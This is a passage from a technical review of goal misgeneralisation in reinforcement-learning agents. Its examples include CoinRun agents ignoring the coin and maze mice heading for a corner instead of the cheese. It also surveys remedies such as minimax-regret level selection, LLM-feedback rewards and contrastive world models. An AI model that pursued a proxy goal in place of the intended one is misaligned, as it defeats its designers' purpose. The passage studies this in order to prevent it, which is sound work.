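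The researchers compared two ways in which squares of the labyrinth can be alike. Two squares have the same best action if, for instance, the agent should go up from both. They are equivalent by symmetry if some relabelling of squares and actions turns one into the other without changing the task. For a relabelling *g*, this means

$$P(s,a,s') = P(gs,ga,gs'), \qquad r(s,a) = r(gs,ga)$$

where *P* gives the probabilities of moving between squares and *r* the reward. In a 2 × 2 grid with the reward in the top right corner, the top left and bottom right squares are equivalent. The agent should go right from one and up from the other, but each is one step from the reward.

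DQN's activations were similar for squares that were equivalent by symmetry, while PPO's were similar for squares with the same best action. Only 5% of pairs with the same best action were also equivalent by symmetry, so overlap between the two groups does not explain PPO's result. The difference seems more likely to come from what the algorithms learn to predict than from how they collect data. Halvagal and colleagues also trained SARSA, which, like DQN, estimates the value of actions but, like PPO, learns from its current policy, and its activations resembled DQN's.

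This finding weakens one reason to expect PPO agents to represent different outcomes separately, namely that the critic's training shapes the shared layers. In the labyrinth, the actor's training influenced those layers more, and the critic's estimates were less accurate than DQN's. A network organised by action could easily represent running towards the coin and running towards the wall in the same way. DQN would not necessarily do better, because the coin and the end of the level both predict the same reward in training.

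The difference between the algorithms may affect performance on new tasks. Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one of three Atari games and then on another, with three runs for each combination. DQN generally benefited from the earlier game, while PPO mostly gained nothing or did worse. The main exception was DQN's move from Space Invaders to Pong, where the direction of the symmetry changes. The researchers describe the link between symmetry and transfer as a correlation, and suggest testing whether it is causal by training PPO to represent symmetry and checking whether its transfer improves.

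### Changing only how the goal looks

Agents in the gridworld experiments stopped using information about the goal, but an agent can also keep using it in too narrow a form. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) studied this in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, using simulated houses where an agent has to find an object such as a bed, fridge or television. They trained eight types of agent in five houses, with five runs of each type per house. They then changed one aspect of a house's appearance at a time, keeping the floor plan, object positions and 25 starting positions the same.

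| Change | Success of PPO |
|---|---|
| None | 0.94 |
| Lighting | 0.95 |
| Sky | 0.75 |
| Walls, floors and ceilings | 0.59 |
| Goal object only | 0.58 |

The researchers replaced the goal object with another of the same kind in the four houses where this was possible. The replacement shifted the image's overall colour distribution by about one level out of 256, compared with about five for the new lighting. The size of the visual change was therefore a poor guide to how much harm it would do.

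PPO agents trained with random colour changes kept a success rate of 0.78 after the goal changed. Agents with a world model or a pretrained image network kept at least 0.82. In the house with the fridge, PPO's success rate fell from 0.94 to 0.33, while a world-model agent's stayed at 0.99. The new fridge had a slightly different shape, but the world-model agent's success suggests that it was no harder to reach.

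Since nothing else in the house changed, the experiment shows that PPO's success depended causally on that object's appearance. The failure is almost the reverse of the one in CoinRun. Replacing the goal object would not have affected an agent that ignored it and went to a memorised place, just as changing the coin's colour would probably not affect an agent that ignores the coin.

It is less clear what the agents did after the change. Srivastava and colleagues recorded whether the agents succeeded but not where they went, so the agents could have wandered aimlessly or gone competently to something else. The researchers did not examine internal states, and they say the next measurement should compare those states at the same positions in the original and altered houses. They also did not test the agents on unfamiliar floor plans. Each house had one fixed goal, so the agents may have partly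 memorised where it was.

The results with pretrained image networks are some evidence that the representation itself affects robustness. When the researchers changed everything about the houses' appearance at once, ordinary PPO succeeded in 29% of episodes. PPO succeeded in 66% when it used features from DINOv2, a pretrained image network that stayed fixed while the agent trained. With features from two other pretrained networks, MAE and I-JEPA, it succeeded in 25% and 37%. MAE and I-JEPA have the same architecture but learned from images in different ways, which probably explains the gap between them. DINOv2 was also larger and trained on more images, so its advantage has several possible causes.

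### Which links are causal

In most of these experiments, the researchers changed something about training and measured the effects on both the network and its behaviour:

| Study | What changed | Effect inside the network or on its use of information | Effect on behaviour | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suau | Updates scaled by the advantage instead of *Q* | The policy kept using the signal or key | Better performance off the usual route | Same gridworld, new trajectories |
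| Hilton's team | More training levels | More interpretable features | More unseen levels completed | New levels, same rules |
| Garcin and colleagues | Separate actor and critic | Less level information in the actor | Higher scores | New levels, same rules |
| Halvagal and colleagues | Learning algorithm | Different situations represented alike | Different transfer | Other games |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Appearance of the goal after training | Not measured | Lower success for PPO | Same floor plan |

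Each change plausibly caused both effects in its row. The link between the two effects is only correlational, because the change could have improved behaviour without acting through the measured representation. Research on training order has the same limit. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* shows that early goals influence later choices, but it does not trace that influence through the activations.

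None of these studies compared outcome separation or goal separation with robustness to changed layouts, and no such comparison seems to exist elsewhere. Suau's tests come closest, because they measured both the policy's use of the goal signal and its performance off the usual route. But they examined the policy's outputs instead of its activations, and they did not change the mazes' layout.

A good measure of robustness to maze layouts already exists. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one set of maze walls, put the cheese in each of 122 possible positions, and recorded a trained mouse's average return for each. This gives a map of where the mouse can and cannot find the cheese. They did this for agents trained with several methods but did not examine the networks' internal representations.

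The missing study could combine such maps with a destination probe. The experimenter would train many mice, changing only the random seed, which is enough to produce different preferences. Comparing mice trained with different cheese regions would be less informative, because a wider region could improve both the probe's score and the mouse's robustness. For a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.77 with 20 mice, and from about 0.34 to 0.63 with 100.

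An experimenter cannot fit a destination probe to a mouse that always goes to the corner, because all its runs have the same label. For such mice, the experimenter could adapt Suau's method by moving the cheese in the image while keeping the mouse at the decision square, then measuring how much each layer and the action probabilities change. If the middle layers changed but the action probabilities did not, the network would still represent the cheese's position without using it to choose an action. If even the early layers barely changed, training would have removed the difference between cheese positions from the network's representations.

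## Training agents to keep the distinction

Ordinary training can produce a mouse that heads for the corner wherever the cheese is. Placing the cheese at random during training can produce one that goes to the cheese instead, but someone has to know in advance to vary its position. Researchers have tried to reduce the need for this knowledge by choosing training levels automatically, by adding information about the reward, and by giving the network an extra objective that shapes its representations. They tested the first two methods with the goal moved away from its proxy. They tested the third mostly on new levels or altered scenes in which no known proxy competed with the goal.

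### Choosing levels by regret

If the cheese is away from the corner in only one training maze out of a thousand, ordinary training has little reason to change a corner-seeking mouse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead train the agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible return. For a policy π in a level θ, this shortfall is the regret:

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

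Minimax-regret training looks for the policy with the lowest regret on the distribution of levels Λ that is worst for it:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \Lambda}\left[G^{R}(\pi;\theta)\right]$$

For example, suppose the cheese is 20 steps away and the discount factor is 0.999. The best possible return is 0.999¹⁹, or about 0.98. A mouse that walks to the corner and stays there gets 0, so its regret is 0.98. In a maze with the cheese in the corner, it has no regret. The cheese is almost always in the corner in the ordinary training mazes, so the mouse's average regret over them is only about 0.001. But an algorithm that picks levels for high regret will keep choosing mazes with displaced cheese until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

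The algorithm needs a way to produce the unusual levels and a reward that is correct in them, but the designer does not have to specify that the corner is a proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a designer's reward may be least reliable in such rare cases.

With those assumptions, they prove that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any distribution over the same levels. Because the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every distribution over those levels, including the one it meets in deployment. If the agent sees only part of the level, some regret may be unavoidable and the guarantee becomes weaker.

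The seemingly simpler method of choosing the levels with the lowest return fails because walls completely cut off the cheese in some mazes. These mazes always have a return of 0, so the method selects them, even though their regret is also 0 because no policy could do better. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this method, unsolvable mazes took up about 80% of the stored levels for most training distributions, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. The resulting agents did badly even with the cheese in the corner.

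### How rare the counterexamples can be

The researchers compared ordinary training with two algorithms that approximate minimax regret. Robust prioritised level replay keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It samples new levels, estimates the agent's regret on them, keeps those with the highest estimates, and trains the agent only on stored levels. The second algorithm, ACCEL, also makes random edits to stored levels and keeps the variants with high regret. In the main maze experiments, the edits could change the walls or the mouse's starting square but not the cheese's position.

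In the Cheese in the Corner task, a mouse explores a 13 × 13 maze, and the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. The share of training mazes with cheese outside that corner ranged from 0.001% to 10%, and the agents were then tested with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Ordinary training produced corner-seeking mice until the share reached about 10%. All the regret-based methods produced agents that generalised correctly at 1%, and some methods did so at lower shares.

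ACCEL with an exact measure of regret was robust at every nonzero share of mazes with displaced cheese tested. At a share of one in 100,000, the training schedule implies that it would draw only about 16 such mazes in the whole run. It could still learn from them because it stored them and made many variants with different walls.

When every training level had the cheese in the corner, these algorithms had no counterexamples to multiply. When ACCEL's edits were also allowed to move the cheese to a random square, it prevented the misgeneralisation even though the original training levels contained no counterexamples. Nobody had to identify the corner as the proxy for this version, but someone still had to include the cheese's position among the things that edits could change.

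A second task, Cheese on a Dish, shows that the form of the input matters too. In training the cheese lies on a dish, and in the test they are apart. The mouse's observation marks the cheese in one channel and the dish in six. With ordinary training, about 1% of the mazes had to be distinguishing ones for the mouse to learn to go to the cheese. When only one channel marked the dish, ordinary training was fairly robust even with a low share of distinguishing mazes, and adding more channels made it more likely to fail. The regret-based algorithms selected distinguishing mazes about equally often however many channels marked the dish. A proxy that is easier to read therefore makes misgeneralisation more likely, and choosing the right levels can counteract this.

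Training for longer was less effective. With one distinguishing maze in a thousand, agents given ordinary training in the dish task gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. When these mazes were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training gave worse results than most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

The main weakness is that regret is hard to estimate. The general-purpose estimator takes the highest return the agent has achieved in a level and subtracts its current average. Suppose the highest possible return in a level is 2.9, but the agent has never got more than 1 and now averages 1. The estimated regret is 0, while the true regret is 1.9, so the algorithm would discard a level that the agent badly needs to train on.

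This seems to have happened in Keys and Chests, where the distinguishing levels have ten keys and only three chests, so an agent rarely achieves a high return by chance. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training there when it used the general-purpose estimator. It did well with the exact measure, but calculating it required checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests in each level. In a more complex environment, a designer who could calculate the best return exactly might have little need to train an agent.

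Mice that failed to get cheese that had been moved could still find their way to the corner, which suggests that they were misgeneralising rather than lost. Even some of the more robust mice failed to get the cheese in certain squares. These behavioural tests cannot show whether regret-based training strengthened the network's representation of the cheese or changed only how the actor used it.

### Two rewards that agree in training

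Minimax-regret training needs the true reward in distinguishing levels. Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid this requirement in CoinRun. They first trained on ordinary levels, then recorded images, without reward information, from the first 50 steps in each of 50 levels where the coin had been moved.

Their Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded ones from training, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end of the level and one for getting the coin. The algorithm is proprietary and the paper does not give its steps, but the paper does describe related methods for classifiers. One of these, DivDis, trains several classifiers to agree on the labelled data and penalises them for making related predictions on unlabelled data. In CoinRun, two candidates might both give a score of 1 to an image with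 the coin beside the end wall, but one could give 1 and the other 0 when the coin is in the middle of a level.

The candidates score the unlabelled images differently, but the images do not show which candidate is right. A person therefore looked at one typical high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the candidate whose image showed the intended goal. This choice takes one bit of information, provided that one of the two candidates is correct. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

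| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Scripted player that moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE agent rewarded by the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE agent rewarded by the chosen candidate | 71.70% |

In the level where the ordinary agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, the ACE agent went back for the coin. This is evidence that its goal had changed. But unlike the ordinary agent, the ACE agent had also practised on moved-coin levels, which could explain some of its advantage. A fairer comparison would give another agent the same extra training with the "reach the end" candidate as its reward. The ACE agent also missed the coin in 28.3% of levels, and the study does not separate deaths on the way to the coin from failures to pursue it.

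The two candidate rewards distinguish the coin from the end of the level, so the method achieves a kind of goal separation in a model of the reward. Armstrong and colleagues did not examine whether the agent's own activations distinguish the two goals.

### Preferences from a language model

A language model can also supply information about the goal. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, tried this in Maze, with the cheese restricted to a region in the top right corner. They trained a PPO agent for two thirds of its 75 million steps, then paused and gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the task and a sample of the agent's trajectories. They asked how the training might fail to generalise, and 80% of the answers identified the problem that the cheese could not be distinguished from its location.

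The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed at random, and formed 1,800 pairs from 158 trajectories. GPT-4 Turbo chose the better trajectory in each pair. It tended to favour whichever came second, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. From these preferences they trained a reward model *r*, which predicts that trajectory 1 is better than trajectory 2 with probability

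$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\sum_{1} r}}{e^{\sum_{1} r} + e^{\sum_{2} r}}$$

Each sum runs over the steps of one trajectory. If the sums are 2 and 1, the probability is 0.73. The agent finished training in the original mazes with this model as its reward.

GPT-4 Turbo solved only 10% of mazes itself, but it correctly judged whether a trajectory reached the cheese in 77 of 100 cases, where guessing would get about 50. Its preferences were therefore noisy but still useful. The agent did better with randomly placed cheese than an agent trained on the ordinary reward for seven sizes of training region (2 to 7, and 9), and about equally well for the others. The largest gain was at size 4. Differences between training runs could explain an improvement at one size, but less easily at seven.

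The method did not help when the region had size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. The reward model had learned from mazes with cheese in many places, but the agent finished its training in mazes where even a perfect reward model could not reward reaching the cheese more than reaching the corner. With a larger region, the agent sometimes reached a junction where the cheese and the corner lay in different directions, so the new reward could affect its choice.

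The agent therefore needs the right reward in situations where its choice of goal matters. Training it in the random mazes with the learned reward would have met this condition at every size. Nait El Barj and Sautory chose not to do this because they wanted a method for designers who cannot change the training environment. They also told GPT-4 Turbo that the goal was the cheese, so the method did not have to discover the intended goal. They measured rewards and did not examine the agent's internals.

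### Grouping observations by what follows

Other methods change the representation without adding information about distinguishing levels. *Improving Zero-shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Similarity Functions* (Mazoure, Kostrikov and colleagues, 2022) trains a network to represent two observations similarly if similar things tend to follow them. The agent learns offline, from a fixed set of recorded experience, and cannot try out new actions.

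The researchers first choose a signal *c*, such as the reward, the actions taken, or features of the observations. For each level, they then learn to predict its discounted future total:

$$G(o_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, c(o_{t+k}, a_{t+k})\right]$$

They rank the observations within each level and divide them into equal groups, because the totals can have different scales in different levels. With ten groups, for example, the top tenth of observations in every level would get the same label. The network learns to predict these labels while learning to choose actions. Too few groups put unlike observations together, and too many make the labels noisy.

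The choice of signal can matter a great deal. Climber, another Procgen game, has two levels with nearly identical situations and expected rewards but very different action sequences. Grouping by actions would treat these situations as different. In a simple jumping task, by contrast, the reward is constant and the actions are more informative.

Mazoure and colleagues built a data set of 5 million steps from 16 Procgen games, using 200 training levels, and tested the agents on the full range of levels. Adding their objective to conservative Q-learning, an offline algorithm, gave better overall results than the algorithm alone or several other ways of shaping representations. The algorithms learned from the same recorded data, so the added objective probably caused the gain. This is stronger evidence that the representation matters than most comparisons provide, but the study did not measure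 whether the activations separated outcomes or goals.

The method could still group a goal with its proxy. In ordinary CoinRun levels, an image taken just before the agent gets the coin has a high predicted reward and also shows the end of the level, so the labels can't separate the coin from the end of the level. Using actions as the signal would not help, since the agent makes the same moves to reach both. The recordings also come from a particular policy, so policy confounding can make that policy's habits look like facts about the environment.

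### Encoding whole trajectories

Success and failure can also serve directly as labels for shaping a representation. *A representational framework for learning and encoding structurally enriched trajectories* (Cătărău-Cotutiu, Mondragón and Alonso, 2025) does this with SETLE, which turns a whole trajectory into a graph of objects, their interactions, the agent's states, and "affordances". Each affordance records an action, the states before and after it, and the reward. A neural network then compresses the graph into a short list of numbers.

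The network trains on three trajectories at a time: an anchor *a*, a positive example *p* and a negative example *n*. The anchor and the positive example are successes in the same task, and the negative example is a failure or comes from another task. If *d* is the distance between two encodings and *m* a chosen margin, the loss is

$$L = \max\left(0,\ d(a,p) - d(a,n) + m\right)$$

With a margin of 1.5, a distance of 0.4 between the two successes, and a distance of 1.2 between a success and the negative example, the loss is 0.7. Training reduces it by bringing the two successes together and pushing the negative example away. A second term makes two views of each graph agree.

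A randomly acting agent generated episodes of at most nine steps in CREATE, a set of physics puzzles about moving a ball, and in MiniGrid, a set of small gridworlds. In CREATE, the best silhouette scores were 0.81 for successful episodes and 0.90 for failed ones, at a margin of 1.5. Replacing the graph's structure with a flat one lowered the scores from 0.77 to 0.71 for successes and from 0.82 to 0.78 for failures.

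These high scores are weak evidence that an agent would represent outcomes separately without being trained to, because this network was trained to separate them. The network also receives the complete trajectory, including the final state and the rewards, so it may be able to read the outcome from its input instead of predicting it. Since the loss also pushes different tasks apart, we can't tell from the separate scores for successes and failures how much of the separation is due to the outcome.

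In MiniGrid, the encodings of successful episodes from an empty room overlapped with those from a room where the agent must use a key to open a door. Cătărău-Cotutiu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the encoding captures the similar structure of the two tasks. This could also make goals harder to separate, because an encoder that leaves out the key and door might also leave out the difference between a goal and its proxy.

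The study reports that adding SETLE to a reinforcement-learning agent improved its success rates, including in difficult tasks with sparse rewards. This suggests that the encodings are useful. But the tests of the encoder did not include cases where the goal and a proxy for it differed, so the outcome labels could not show whether the encoder had learned the goal or the proxy.

### A boundary between success and failure

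WorldGuide, the robot-training method by Liu and colleagues, pairs successes with failures that look similar, which makes the comparison harder. It uses a world model that predicts the features of future images from the current image and a planned series of actions. If the model learns only from successes, it may predict that a slightly misplaced grip will still lift the object.

Training has three stages. In the first, the world model learns to predict what happens in both successful and failed trajectories. The failures come from disturbed simulations and from unfinished versions of the robot's policy. In the second stage, the researchers push the model's predictions for each matched success and failure apart. If *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the predictions for a matched pair, the loss for that pair is

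$$L_{\mathrm{con}} = \max\left(0,\ 0.7 - d(z^{+}, z^{-})\right)$$

A pair at a distance of 0.5 adds 0.2 to the loss, while a pair at 0.9 adds nothing. The distance *d* gives extra weight to the moments and features that the model treats as important. The model keeps training on prediction, so it has to preserve information about what happens next.

In the third stage, the world model stays fixed and helps train the robot's policy. The policy learns to imitate expert actions and gets a reward if the predicted result of its own actions is close to a successful demonstration. The robot does not use the world model's predictions after training.

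Liu and colleagues measured outcome separation by fitting linear probes to the predicted features in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. They reduced the features to their main directions of variation, then fitted a logistic regression, keeping all the data from each episode in the same part of the data split. A second, "boundary" probe compared the last 150 frames before an error with late frames from successful episodes, so that it could not succeed just by telling early frames from late ones.

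| What the probe was tested on | AUROC before the second stage | AUROC after it |
|---|---|---|
| Critical moments | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Whole episodes | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Early part of episodes | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Middle part of episodes | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Near the failure | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Near the failure, boundary probe | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| After the failure, boundary probe | 0.74 | 0.85 |

The boundary probe was fitted without any frames from after a failure, so the last row tests whether it works on a new stage of the episode. The paper reports that result inconsistently, giving the final AUROC as 0.74 in one passage.

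Contrasting matched pairs improved the probes most in the middle of episodes and near the failure. The probes were tested on new episodes but not on new tasks or layouts, so they could still have used differences in difficulty. They scored low early in the episode, so the starting scene probably explains only part of the later separation.

The second stage also raised the robots' success rate in RoboTwin, a set of two-armed manipulation tasks, from 83.0% to 85.7% in ordinary scenes and from 83.5% to 86.1% in randomised ones. Another experiment changed only the reward in the third stage. Two simpler rewards, which hardly separated success from failure (AUROC 0.47 to 0.50), produced success rates of 81.0% and 82.5% in ordinary scenes. The full reward, which had an AUROC of 0.85, produced the 85.7% success rate.

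These comparisons are good evidence that training with a signal that separates outcomes can improve a policy. They do not show that the policy's own activations separate outcomes better, because the probes were applied to the world model. On physical robots, WorldGuide succeeded in 11 of 60 trials and the two comparison policies in 7 of 60 each, a difference that could easily be due to chance. None of the tests moved an intended goal away from a known proxy.

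### Why success labels cannot break the tie

The methods need different kinds of information about the intended goal, and their tests measured different things:

| Method | Information about the goal | Separation measured | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret | True reward in unusual levels | None in activations | Goal moved away from the proxy, or keys made more plentiful than chests |
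| ACE | Ordinary rewards and one human choice | Between two candidate rewards | Coin moved |
| Language-model preferences | Description of the goal and comparisons of trajectories | None in activations | Cheese moved |
| Generalized Similarity Functions | Recorded rewards or another signal | None by outcome or goal | New levels or backgrounds |
| SETLE | Success and failure labels | Outcome, in a separate encoder | New episodes in the encoder tests |
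| WorldGuide | Demonstrations and labelled failures | Outcome, in the world model | Randomised scenes |

SETLE and WorldGuide use labels that record whether a trajectory succeeded. If the proxy predicts those labels perfectly, contrasting successes with failures cannot remove it. For a trajectory τ, let *g*(τ) be 1 if the agent gets the coin and 0 otherwise, and let *h*(τ) be 1 if it reaches the end of the level and 0 otherwise. In ordinary CoinRun levels,

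$$g(\tau) = h(\tau) = \text{success label}$$

An encoder that outputs *g* and one that outputs *h* then give the same number for each trajectory in the data, and so the same distances between trajectories. Any loss calculated from the encodings and the labels is therefore equal for both. A larger margin would not change this.

Careful matching does not solve the problem either. Suppose an experimenter pairs a run that gets the coin with a nearly identical run that falls into the last pit. The encoder must tell them apart, but the successful run has reached both the coin and the end of the level, and the failed run has reached neither. Matching removes differences in scenery and timing, but the proxy, reaching the end of the level, still coincides perfectly with the label.

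Only trajectories in which the coin and the end of the level come apart can break the tie:

| Gets the coin | Reaches the end | Correct label | Label predicted by the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Success | Success |
| No | No | Failure | Failure |
| No | Yes | Failure | Success |
| Yes | No | Success | Failure |

The cases in the first two rows occur in ordinary levels. The third requires a level where the coin has been moved and the agent runs past it, and the fourth requires one where the agent gets the coin before the end. A useful matched pair would be two runs of the same level, one where the agent takes a coin from a ledge and one where it passes beneath the ledge and continues to the end.

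A few runs that reach the end of the level without the coin might have little effect if the experimenter samples pairs at random. Suppose these runs make up 1% of failures, and all the successes come from ordinary levels. An encoder that detects only the end of the level would give these runs the same encoding as the successes. With WorldGuide's margin of 0.7, each pair that includes one would add 0.7 to the loss, but the average over all pairs would rise by only 0.007. The experimenter could sample these pairs more often, much as minimax-regret training repeats the levels where the agent does worst. Matching by appearance might help, because these runs look more like successes than most other failures do.

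Unlabelled images of moved coins can help only if someone then says which goal is right, as in ACE. Even if better labels teach an encoder to distinguish the coin from the end of the level, the actor may not use that distinction.

To measure how much the representation itself contributes, an experimenter could train one encoder with moved-coin examples and another without them, then freeze both. For each encoder, they would train one new actor on ordinary levels only and another on a mix of ordinary and moved-coin levels. If the actor trained only on ordinary levels pursued moved coins more often with the first encoder than with the second, the representation alone would have improved goal generalisation. If only the actors trained on the mix pursued moved coins, the first encoder might still make this behaviour easier to learn, but the actor would also need to train on moved-coin examples.
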